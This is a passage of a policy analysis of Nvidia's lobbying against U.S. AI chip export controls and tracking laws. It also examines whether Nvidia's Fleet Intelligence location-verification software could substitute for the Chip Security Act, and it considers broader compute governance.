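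### What the lobbying figures cover

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. Nvidia reported spending $90,000 in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Over the same period, it went from four lobbyists to 34. The SIA spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025.

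Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill, Eastland reports. That is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025, when it was also arguing over the H20 and the Chip Security Act. Lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on but don't divide the money among them, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much it spent on the GAIN AI Act.

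CBS News reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, but it did not give a period or breakdown for that figure. Nvidia and the SIA together spent less than $7 million in 2025. Spending from other years could account for the difference. Even $7 million overstates the amount spent on lobbying over chip sales to China, because the SIA also lobbies for all its members on other matters, such as trade in critical supply chains.

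These sums are small for Nvidia, which currently makes $5 million in profit about every ten minutes. They also leave out some of the most important contacts. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't have to register as lobbyists, so Huang's visits to the president don't have to appear under his name in lobbying reports.

The SIA's political fund also gives money to candidates. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, received $11,000 between 2016 and 2026, more than any other legislator. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, received $2,500. Despite these donations, the committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0.

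### One company, two voices

The SIA represents 99 per cent of the American semiconductor industry by revenue, its vice-president David Isaacs told a Senate committee (Isaacs (2025)). But its positions may not reflect a consensus among its members. Teter has sat on the association's board since 2018, and a former SIA official told CBS News that colleagues grew frustrated because the association "would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". The same person said Nvidia vetoed a conciliatory line in which the SIA recognised officials' national-security concerns.

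The former official spoke anonymously, and the SIA did not comment. If the account is right, a legislator who heard the same objection from Nvidia and the SIA may have been hearing only Nvidia's view. Other SIA members could still have agreed with Nvidia, since many of the proposed rules would also have applied to them.

Teter also had a conflict of interest inside Nvidia. He oversaw the company's legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026). His compliance staff had to find out whether customers were smuggling chips, while he was telling Washington that Nvidia had no large problem with smuggling. Any smuggling his staff found would have weakened his lobbyists' case. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it was adding executives for compliance and security who would report to Huang, according to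 a Wall Street Journal profile in Hindustan Times, *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*.

### Four contests

Nvidia or its trade association fought over four measures between January 2025 and December 2026.

| Measure | Period | What the company or the SIA wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | January to May 2025 | Withdrawal | The government dropped it |
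| H20 and H200 sales to China | April to December 2025 | Permission to sell | Trump allowed both, for a share of the revenue |
| GAIN AI Act | September to December 2025 | Removal from the defence bill | Congress left it out |
| Chip Security Act | May 2025 to December 2026 | No compulsory tracking | Leaders agreed to include a weakened version in the defence bill |

The repeal of the diffusion rule is the weakest evidence of Nvidia's power. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, and Teter called it a "legal morass". Oracle fought it too. A new president from the other party had plenty of reasons to undo it, and might have done so even if Nvidia had not objected.

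The rule's withdrawal made it more important to track where chips went, since there would be no caps on how many each country could buy. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same month, and TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* presents the bill as a successor to the rule, a way to monitor exports instead of simply banning them.

### Permission to sell to China

Access to the president mattered most in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip. In early April 2025 the administration had restrictions on the chip ready. Huang then attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Two people with knowledge of the plan told NPR that the White House then put it on hold (*Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, KIOS, 2025). One said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres.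 Neither could say whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

Later that month, the government required a licence for the H20 after all, and Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge.

Huang had more success in July, when he told Trump that the restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance and said Nvidia would invest as much as $500 billion in the United States, according to *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, a Wall Street Journal account in Mint. The administration reversed itself shortly after they met. In August Trump asked for 20 per cent of the proceeds in return for the licences, and Huang bargained him down to 15. The White House's technology staff had not examined the idea before Trump proposed it. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, with the government to take 25 per cent.

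Beijing also had an interest in Huang's success. After the reversal, it cleared a $35 billion deal between American chip-software companies that it had held up for about a year. It also froze an inquiry into an earlier Nvidia acquisition. Chinese leaders hoped these moves would encourage Huang to keep lobbying for looser controls, according to Mint.

After Trump agreed to the H200 sales, the Commerce Department drafted the licence conditions and shared them with Nvidia early in 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and they sent back edits. Teter then joined a call with several government agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. These details come from a House committee's summary of his testimony, which Reuters described in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026). It was unclear whether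 Commerce adopted any of the edits.

The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. That is a fair reason to consult Nvidia, which knows things about its products that officials don't, but a weaker reason to let the future buyers comment, through Nvidia, on conditions meant to keep the chips from China's military.

Semafor reported that on a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and that the president "wants this to go fast". According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays the report, Nvidia objected to a draft requirement that sellers know who their cloud customers were. The draft would also have made sellers vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. BIS's January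 2026 policy still required buyers to screen their own customers.

Nvidia gained less than its access in Washington might suggest, because its lobbying removed only the American barrier to selling these chips in China. By the time it had permission to sell the H20, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying it, and they later held back most of the H200s.

### How the GAIN AI Act fell out of the defence bill

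The SIA's president, Neuffer (2025), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 5 September 2025 to ask them to keep the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill. He argued that no company could truthfully certify that all American demand for a chip had been met, and that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest in buying the chip. He added that companies make many chips to order, so even normal production time might count as a "backlog". He also objected that the bill covered gaming chips and more than 140 countries that the existing controls did not.

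Better drafting could have met some of these objections, and negotiators apparently did narrow the bill. By December it covered only sales to China and other countries under an arms embargo, according to *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Nvidia still opposed it, so the number of countries covered cannot have been the company's main concern.

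Huang came to Washington on 3 December 2025 to see Trump and leading members of Congress. By then the negotiators had left the measure out. Huang called the decision "wise" and said the bill would have been even more harmful to the United States than the diffusion rule. A year later, when Banks reminded him of this, he said he did not recall the remark or know the bill's details.

Nvidia led the campaign against the provision, but White House officials also lobbied against it, and Trump announced the H200 sales within days. Outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia persuaded the White House or the two simply wanted the same thing. Corporate money alone did not decide the outcome, since Microsoft and Amazon, both among the richest companies in the world, were on the losing side.

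### The campaign against compulsory tracking

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations, including the SIA and the technology industry group TechNet, wrote to the two senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. The associations wanted Congress to give enforcement agencies more money first and to treat technical requirements as a last resort. They also asked for proof that any method worked in real conditions before a law required it.

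The CAIS Action Fund called this a "Catch-22", because nobody can validate a system at global scale without first deploying it at global scale. That is true of the strictest version of the associations' demand. A large voluntary trial would have avoided this problem, but the associations proposed a review by NIST instead. Such a review could assess a design, but could not show how thousands of unwilling owners would behave.

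The letter cannot have prompted the bill's most important concessions. Six days before the associations wrote it, the draft of 15 July had already added inspections and company certifications as alternatives to a location mechanism. If the industry brought about those changes, it did so in private.

Former congressional staff members told Semafor that Nvidia privately made several claims to them in 2025: that it could not build what the bill required, that tracking would take entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool it anyway. One said a committee spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices. Others said the company got a range of bills weakened by relying on most aides' lack of technical training, according to Freedom Bunker.

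Nvidia's technical knowledge gave it influence, because a legislator's aide with a law degree usually can't check what the company says about its chips. The same imbalance affected the argument about smuggling. When people raised concerns, Nvidia often asked them for the chips' serial numbers, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Someone who had noticed a suspicious company in Malaysia could seldom get these without entering its data centre.

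Foster, who had designed computer chips as a physicist, could check Nvidia's claims better than most. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and he said its representatives agreed. If both accounts are accurate, Nvidia was more pessimistic with people who knew less. But the evidence is anonymous recollections and the word of a co-sponsor, and the conversations may have been about different designs.

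Nobody has published a record of who asked for each change to the bill's text, and not all the changes favoured the industry. The committee strengthened the reporting duty in March 2026, but Huizenga's amendment in June made it optional. The amendment also tied the whole requirement to the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which suited companies with good access to that department. The SIA's statement of 3 March had no visible effect on the committee, which voted unanimously for the bill 23 days later.

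### What supporters stand to gain

Some of the bill's supporters have money at stake too. GeoComply sells software that checks where people and devices are, and says its technology runs on more than 200 million devices. In February 2026 it published a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The two organizations predict that location verification would become the main way to comply, although the bill would also accept inspections. They also point out that the Treasury recommends geolocation to companies that must enforce financial sanctions, a precedent for the kind of service GeoComply sells.

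The paper gives only the upper end of CNAS's estimate, which is that up to 40 per cent of China's AI computing for training and up to 30 per cent for running models depends on smuggled chips. CNAS's range for the number of smuggled chips was very wide, so the top figures alone give readers a poor idea of how uncertain the estimate is. The paper's technical explanation is mostly sound and agrees with that of researchers who have nothing to sell.

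A tracking company could gain far less than Nvidia could lose in sales to China, but Olson's argument applies to both. A contract worth $10 million a year, which would mean little to Nvidia, would matter a good deal to a specialist supplier. GeoComply could also gain nothing, because Nvidia has built its own software and other chip makers might do the same.

Advocacy groups are harder to assess. The American Security Fund, for example, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign for legislation without having to publish its donors' names. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies that would profit from the bill fund the group.

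More is known about who funds some of the research groups. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant and has also supported the Center for AI Safety. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, which favours tight controls on chips and competes with Chinese developers. The foundation's long record of spending on AI risk is a simpler explanation for the grants than any hope of profit. But several of the studies that legislators rely on come from groups with a common funder, so their agreement counts for less than it would among unconnected groups.

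The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Chip Security Act even though it receives money from technology companies. In August 2025 its director of AI policy, Sam Hammond, wrote on social media that Nvidia was "arming China's military". Hammond says Nvidia then emailed his boss to complain that the organisation was not living up to its ideals, and offered a meeting between Teter and its top lawyer. A think tank that depends on corporate donors may find such an email hard to ignore, but the foundation did not change its position.

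Democrats have a political interest in investigating Nvidia. They campaigned in 2026 partly against the AI industry and its data centres, and won both chambers of Congress. An investigation would let them continue that campaign in office. None of these interests makes the case for tracking wrong, but they are a reason not to trust supporters' claims about smuggling more readily than Nvidia's.

### Why 2026 ended differently

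In 2025, senators wanted the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill, but negotiators dropped it in the final talks between the two chambers. When senators sought to include the Chip Security Act a year later, the negotiators agreed to keep it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act.

People in Washington often cite the scandal around Huang as the reason. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, according to Infobae.

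But the Chip Security Act had made considerable progress before November. In January, a month after Trump allowed the H200 sales, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act. In March prosecutors filed the Supermicro charges. That month Cotton and Huizenga cited the arrests in a letter to the commerce secretary, released by Cotton's Senate office, and the committee approved the Chip Security Act. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed the whistleblower bill, sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, in May. By July the Chip Security Act was in the package of changes to the Senate's defence bill.

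The prosecutions explain this progress better than the scandal does. In 2025 Nvidia could tell an undecided legislator that there was no evidence of diversion. By May 2026 Fortune (2026) was describing "a growing list of smuggling cases", the largest of which involved a co-founder of a major maker of servers that use Nvidia's chips. The H200 decision probably helped too, because it convinced some Republicans that they could not leave export controls to the president.

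The 2026 text of the bill was also easier to support than the original for members of Congress who worried about kill switches or the burden on cloud companies. That may explain the unanimous committee vote, but it doesn't explain the final negotiations very well, because the negotiators also kept the AI Overwatch Act, a much harsher measure that would stop sales of a whole generation of chips to China.

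By November 2026 the remaining obstacle was the White House, whose alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies had helped to stall earlier bills, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The White House had never been as hostile to tracking as it was to the GAIN AI Act. In August 2025 a senior official said the government was exploring better ways to track chips and wanted to work with the industry on this, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). In November 2026 the White House added its own provisions to the AI Overwatch Act, and officials offered technical comments on the Match Act. The administration had still not endorsed either bill, according to The Korea Times. This was enough for the negotiators, because the White House was not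 lobbying against the bills as it had against the GAIN AI Act.

The scandal probably had its greatest effect here. It made Nvidia harder to defend publicly and weakened Huang, the executive whose access to Trump had helped the company most. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. No one has shown that Trump and Congress made such a deal.

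The election came nine days before Huang's resignation, so it is difficult to separate their effects. Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official now at CNAS, said the scandal, the election and the timing of the defence bill had together raised the chances of passage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Republicans still controlled the Congress that was negotiating, and their outgoing speaker, Mike Johnson, backed several of the measures. The election may have mattered mainly because blocking the mild version in December could have meant facing a stricter one in 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, supports the bills, and Foster has promised a stricter one.

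The bill most likely entered the negotiations because of the prosecutions and, to a lesser extent, its weaker text, and stayed there because the White House held back. Without the scandal, Nvidia might have been able to ask for the same help it received in 2025. This can't be proved, because the negotiators met in private and the reporters' sources on the talks were anonymous.

Nvidia and its allies may still get changes to the defence bill. Eastland notes that the White House typically lobbies for final amendments at the last stage. A veto is less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump wants the bill's military spending too much to reject it over chips.

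If the bill becomes law, the lobbying will move to the Commerce Department, because under the June text its recommendations would decide how much companies have to do. Teter has been in regular contact with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. He sometimes called them several times a day, two people told CBS News. A former department official said the agency had come to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. The department did not comment on those claims, but a spokesman for Kessler has said BIS enforces the rules strictly as written. Congress has begun to examine the relationship. Tim Scott threatened to subpoena Lutnick after Lutnick appeared to back out of testifying on 10 December, and the White House then said he would appear on another date, according to The Korea Times.

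## Can a seller's own tracking replace a legal requirement?

Nvidia built tracking software while lobbying against a law that would have required such software. It first offered the software as an option, then within a year made it compulsory for some foreign customers. Whether this makes a law unnecessary depends on what the software can prove and who can make a reluctant customer use it.

### From an option to a condition of sale

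Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres manage power, heat and faults. The company did not mention smuggling, and it added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to control smuggling, because operators could decline to take part.

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. It was free to anyone who owned, ran or rented Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, had tried it early. Nvidia still presented it mainly as a maintenance tool.

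In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. Nvidia did not say whether existing partners would also have to enrol, according to Tom's Hardware. The company set this condition before Huang resigned on 12 November and before BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". In its statement, carried in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the company describes the software as a way for customers to confirm which chips they have, and where, when BIS audits them. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen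 to a company that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). It is also unclear whether "non-US" includes an American-owned neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia.

Nvidia announced several management changes the same day. A new chief compliance officer will oversee export controls and report to both Huang and the board. The chief security officer, Saša Zdjelar, and a new vice-president for global intelligence and national security will report directly to Huang. The vice-president's team will assess the risks that products and customers pose. The board had already set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November.

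Teter had overseen both compliance and lobbying, and these changes appear to separate them. But they put compliance under Huang, the chief executive, while Congress is examining his own dealings with Megaspeed. Reuters, cited by Infobae, raised concentrating power in Huang's hands as a possible governance problem. The main safeguard against it is the compliance officer's separate line to the board.

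### What the software can prove

An operator installs the agent, the program that reads each server's data, and enrols it with Nvidia's cloud service, and the machine appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes. Nvidia's *Architecture* lists sending data to an outside service as optional, so the agent can run without reporting to anyone. A neocloud under the new requirement would presumably have to turn reporting on.

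Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Each check includes a fresh random number, so an operator cannot reuse an old answer.

For older chips, which include the Hopper generation and, since version 1.4, the A100, the service has to rely on what the agent reports. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so a dishonest operator could in principle modify it to keep reporting the serial numbers of H100s after selling them to someone in China.

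Even a successful attestation does not show where a chip is. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* says that, for each machine, the service records a city, map coordinates and the public internet address from which the data arrives, but it does not explain how Nvidia works out the location. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia also has not said how it will verify location in audits.

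A seller could locate a chip by looking up its internet address in a database or by using timing. The version Reuters described in December 2025 reportedly used timing. According to Tom's Hardware, it was about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation.

The method matters if an operator wants to cheat. Suppose someone moves a Blackwell GPU to Shenzhen but routes its internet traffic through a computer in Johor. The attestation would pass because the chip is genuine, and a lookup would place the chip in Johor. A timed, signed reply would expose the trick because it would take too long to arrive. If Fleet Intelligence relies on lookups alone, it can catch only smugglers who don't disguise their traffic this way.

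### What BIS would see in an audit

Operators can produce an inventory report that lists each machine's GPU serial numbers, location and latest integrity check result. The report also gives the dates the operator enrolled each machine and, where relevant, removed it. The customer downloads the file and would then hand it to BIS.

Customers can ask for a report that Nvidia has signed cryptographically. Anyone with Nvidia's public key and a free tool can then confirm that the service produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends signed reports for "regulatory compliance, audits, and supply-chain verification workflows".

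The signature does not prove that the agent's data was true or that the list is complete. An operator can choose which groups of machines to include before requesting the signed file. In the Malaysian data centre with 5,000 GPUs, a signed list of 4,500 would be just as valid as one of all 5,000. BIS would have to compare the list with the seller's shipping records to find the missing 500, but that comparison would tell an officer which serial numbers to look for.

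The service has also had an error that matters more in an audit than in maintenance. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.3 fixed a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for Blackwell-generation GB200 chips. Smugglers have copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors, so an auditor might have mistaken the duplicates for evidence of fraud.

### 100,000 GPUs out of how many?

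Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs but, as Trading Center points out, it gave no total for comparison. A rough total can be estimated from Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and about $107.6 billion a year later. If it rose evenly from quarter to quarter, data-centre revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was about $346 billion. Assuming Nvidia earned between $40,000 and $80,000 for each GPU, including the networking equipment sold with it, the company would have sold 4.3 million to 8.6 million GPUs in that year.

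On those figures, Fleet Intelligence covers about 1 to 2 per cent of one year's sales. Its share of all data-centre GPUs in use must be lower, because many older chips are still running. If Nvidia's claim of "tens of millions" of GPUs in approved countries refers to comparable chips, the share is half a per cent at most.

That comparison is somewhat unfair because most of those GPUs belong to large American cloud companies and other customers to whom the new requirement does not apply. A better measure would be the share of foreign neoclouds' GPUs that the software covers, but Nvidia has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

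A 2025 agreement allowed the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 500,000 advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. C4ADS has linked Megaspeed, a customer under investigation, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, which would be about 115,000 GPUs at $40,000 each. Megaspeed alone may therefore have bought more GPUs than Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026.

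Nvidia has not said who owns the 100,000 GPUs either. Until that month, companies mostly joined by choice, and a company diverting chips had little reason to join. The number should grow once the requirement takes effect, but it will be weak evidence about smuggling unless Nvidia also says how many foreign neoclouds have not enrolled.

### A company's promise and a legal duty

The table compares Nvidia's requirement, as announced, with the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act.

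| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Neoclouds outside the US that use Nvidia's GPUs | All sellers of covered chips that are exported, resold or moved abroad |
| When it starts | No date announced | One year after enactment |
| Who holds the data | The customer, through a service that Nvidia hosts | Usually companies, but Commerce may demand it and keep a register |
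| Who checks the checker | Anyone can read the agent's code, but Nvidia runs the service | Commerce assesses the methods and reports to Congress |
| What happens when a chip stops reporting | The dashboard marks the machine as offline | The seller must tell BIS if it cannot rule out diversion to China, provided Commerce adopts that duty |
| Penalty | None announced, though Nvidia could stop supplying the customer | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
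| Who can withdraw it | Nvidia, at any time | Congress, though Commerce could write weak rules or grant a waiver |

Nvidia's requirement would have covered Megaspeed. It would probably also have covered OBON, the Bangkok company in the Supermicro case, which was supposedly building AI infrastructure. It would not have covered Janford Realtor, and a smuggler could avoid it by posing as a factory or a university. The Act would apply to all of these buyers. But Nvidia could ask neoclouds to enrol chips they already own, which the Act would not cover until someone moved or resold them.

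An operator can stop a server's reports with a single command, which Nvidia's *Usage* recommends for machines going out of service. Since version 1.7, customers have also been able to set machines to be removed automatically after a certain time offline. Removed machines stay in the inventory reports with the date of removal, so an investigator could find them. But Nvidia has not said whether anyone must investigate, how quickly, or whether BIS would be told. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures.

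Nvidia's strongest sanction is its control over supply. While chips are scarce, a neocloud that loses access to new ones may lose its business. Nvidia can also act on a suspicion, without the proof a court would need, and by July 2026 it had removed more than half of its approved buyers in Asia. But the threat of losing future supply does little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment. The sanction also depends on Nvidia's own staff and partners to enforce it, and they failed to do so when Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia had blocked sales to it.

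Commerce could decide under the June text that Fleet Intelligence meets the law, but it should be cautious about doing so. Nvidia's public documentation describes little more than inventory software and network-based location with attestation added, and CSET judged both methods too easy to defeat. The system could meet CSET's standard if Nvidia added timed, signed replies and backed them up with surprise visits.

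Fleet Intelligence is therefore more likely to become Nvidia's way of complying with a law than to replace one. Huang nearly conceded this on 3 December, when he told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

The software could still be useful before any law takes effect. Commerce might not issue a final rule until December 2027, and nobody has published data on how often honest companies' GPUs stop responding. Nvidia's service already shows operators what percentage of their machines have been online over the last ten days. If Nvidia published that figure for all enrolled neoclouds, Commerce could use it to set a grace period that keeps false alarms to a number BIS can handle.

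### Other chip makers and the trade association

A neocloud that doesn't want to install Nvidia's software could try to buy from AMD. AMD publishes open-source tools for monitoring its data-centre GPUs, but these help owners look after their machines and do not prove to anyone else where the machines are. It is unclear whether AMD would make location reporting a condition of sale. The Chip Security Act would prevent buyers from avoiding location tracking by switching to AMD.

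In 2015, NIST and Intel engineers published a demonstration of a related idea. A security chip inside a server stored a label giving the server's location, and cloud software ran sensitive work only on servers with the right label. Because the server's owner wrote the label, the system suited a company that wanted to keep its data in one country, but it would not help a seller that distrusted the owner.

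Intel has also offered a service, Trust Authority, that can check attestation evidence from other companies' hardware, including Nvidia's H100. This suggests an outside body could verify Nvidia's chips without relying entirely on Nvidia's own service.

Google reportedly tracks the AI chips in its own network, but it would need something closer to Fleet Intelligence for chips it placed in a foreign neocloud's data centre.

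The SIA's known position is still the one Neuffer set out in March 2026, when he opposed blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms. Nvidia's requirement does not strictly contradict that position, because Nvidia chose the software itself and the agent runs on the server. But the requirement weakens the SIA's claim that such features are "unproven", since the association's best-known member now relies on one to satisfy government auditors.

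### Why did Nvidia change its position?

As recently as the dispute over the Chip Security Act, Nvidia was saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The company can still say this because Fleet Intelligence is not secret. But it has since decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, perhaps to avoid a stricter law or limit its legal exposure, or perhaps because it accepted that tracking works.

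Economists have studied how companies regulate themselves to avoid a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In a simplified version of their argument, supporters of a law will fight for it only if:

value of the law − value of the company's own scheme > cost of getting the law passed

Suppose the law is worth 100 to its supporters, and passing it would take time and political effort they value at 60. A voluntary scheme worth a little over 40 would be enough to make them stop pursuing the law. If a scandal reduces the time and effort needed to 20, the company has to offer a scheme worth more than 80. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for the theory in American pollution data, where companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups had grown and regulation was a greater threat.

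Nvidia's behaviour fits this pattern, because it offered more as the Chip Security Act became more likely to pass. But the November announcement came only three days before congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the NDAA, which was very late for an attempt to stop it. Nvidia may instead have been preparing for the Commerce Department's rules, since asking officials to accept a working system is easier than persuading them to require nothing.

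Legal exposure better explains the timing. Nvidia had received subpoenas, BIS had just published a rule requiring exporters to find out more about foreign data centres, and Huang was to appear before congressional investigators the next day. Legislators had also urged Commerce, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee, not to renew licences for Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asian intermediaries until Nvidia had strengthened its compliance programme. BIS's penalty guidelines give companies credit for effective compliance programmes and for correcting problems after a violation. S&P Global Ratings had also warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating, partly because of the diversion allegations.

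Most of what Nvidia announced on 30 November, including the new executives, site visits and remote-access rules, also concerned compliance in general. A company that wanted only to defeat a tracking bill would not have needed all of this.

But tracking carries its own legal risk, because investigators could treat a seller that ignored warnings as having known about diversion. As worded, the announcement makes customers responsible for verifying location, and Nvidia does not automatically see every customer's location data. This protects customers' privacy, but it could also let Nvidia cite a tracking system while learning little from it.

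There is good evidence that Nvidia had accepted the technology before November. It had demonstrated the software privately by the time Reuters reported on it in December 2025, and Foster says its representatives told him that tracking was feasible. It also added signed reports for auditors in version 1.5 of the service. The service had reached version 1.9 by December 2026, so Nvidia probably built the reports well before it announced the requirement. But a company can believe that tracking works and still not want a law that requires it. In the November statement, as Martin reports it, Nvidia asked Congress to write the remote-access rules into law, but it is not reported to have asked for the same with tracking.

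The evidence suggests that Nvidia could act quickly because it already had working software, and that legal pressure made it act when it did. A wish to influence future rules probably also contributed, but there is less evidence for this.

Nvidia's later conduct should make its motives clearer. If the company was mainly trying to weaken the law, it will probably ask Commerce to accept Fleet Intelligence without site visits, or cite the software as a reason for a waiver. Either request would appear in its comments on the draft rule, which Commerce might publish in September 2027. If Nvidia was mainly concerned about legal exposure, penalties and licences should come up more than accuracy in the minutes of its new board committee and its correspondence with BIS. Investigators may obtain those records, though the public may not.

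A company that had come to believe in tracking would publish its system's error rates, let outsiders try to defeat the system, and extend the requirement to American-owned neoclouds abroad and other foreign buyers. It would also disclose how many customers it had cut off for failing to report. Nvidia could do most of this within a few months, without waiting for Congress or the Commerce Department.

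## How do these interests affect wider control of computing power?

Location checks show where a chip is. Some researchers and officials want to go further and use chips to control what companies do with AI, for example by limiting who can train the most powerful models or by slowing all developers down together. Researchers call this "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power. It would require far more from chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers than the Chip Security Act does. It would also burden some American companies that benefit from keeping chips out of China.

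### Why chips are a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy a program. Officials can also count chips and work out how much computing those chips can do. Few companies make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, and only ASML made the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The paper rates computing power "high" on all four counts, and neither data nor algorithms "high" on any.

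Because officials can count computing power, they can write rules about the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 hardware measures. The total comes from a simple formula:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed in use × seconds

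An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A Malaysian data centre with 5,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about 58 days if each ran at 40 per cent of that speed.

This count is a better guide to general-purpose models than to specialised ones, some of which could be dangerous with little computing power. Better algorithms and chips also make any given ability cheaper to achieve, so a fixed threshold misses more of the danger each year. Sastry and colleagues would still leave small-scale computing alone, because controlling it would intrude on many more people.

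### What chip makers can refuse

A government that wants to control computing power has to deal with only a few companies, which makes monitoring easier but leaves it without alternatives if they won't cooperate. For example, only Nvidia can add a circuit to an Nvidia chip. A company can resist without breaking the law by telling legislators that a method is infeasible, withholding the technical details they would need to check that claim, or pressing for wording that leaves the decision to a friendly government department.

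A chip maker's resistance to a measure should depend on how the measure affects its sales. Location checks don't affect lawful sales, but slowing AI development might mean limiting how many chips companies can make. Sastry and colleagues doubt that AI chip makers would welcome such limits, although in theory producers sometimes do, because scarcity raises prices. Suppose a company sells 100 chips for $40,000 each and spends $10,000 on each, for a profit of $3 million. Under a quota of 80 chips, it would have to charge $47,500 each to make the same profit. If buyers would pay that, a company with Nvidia's power over prices could already have sold fewer chips at a higher price.

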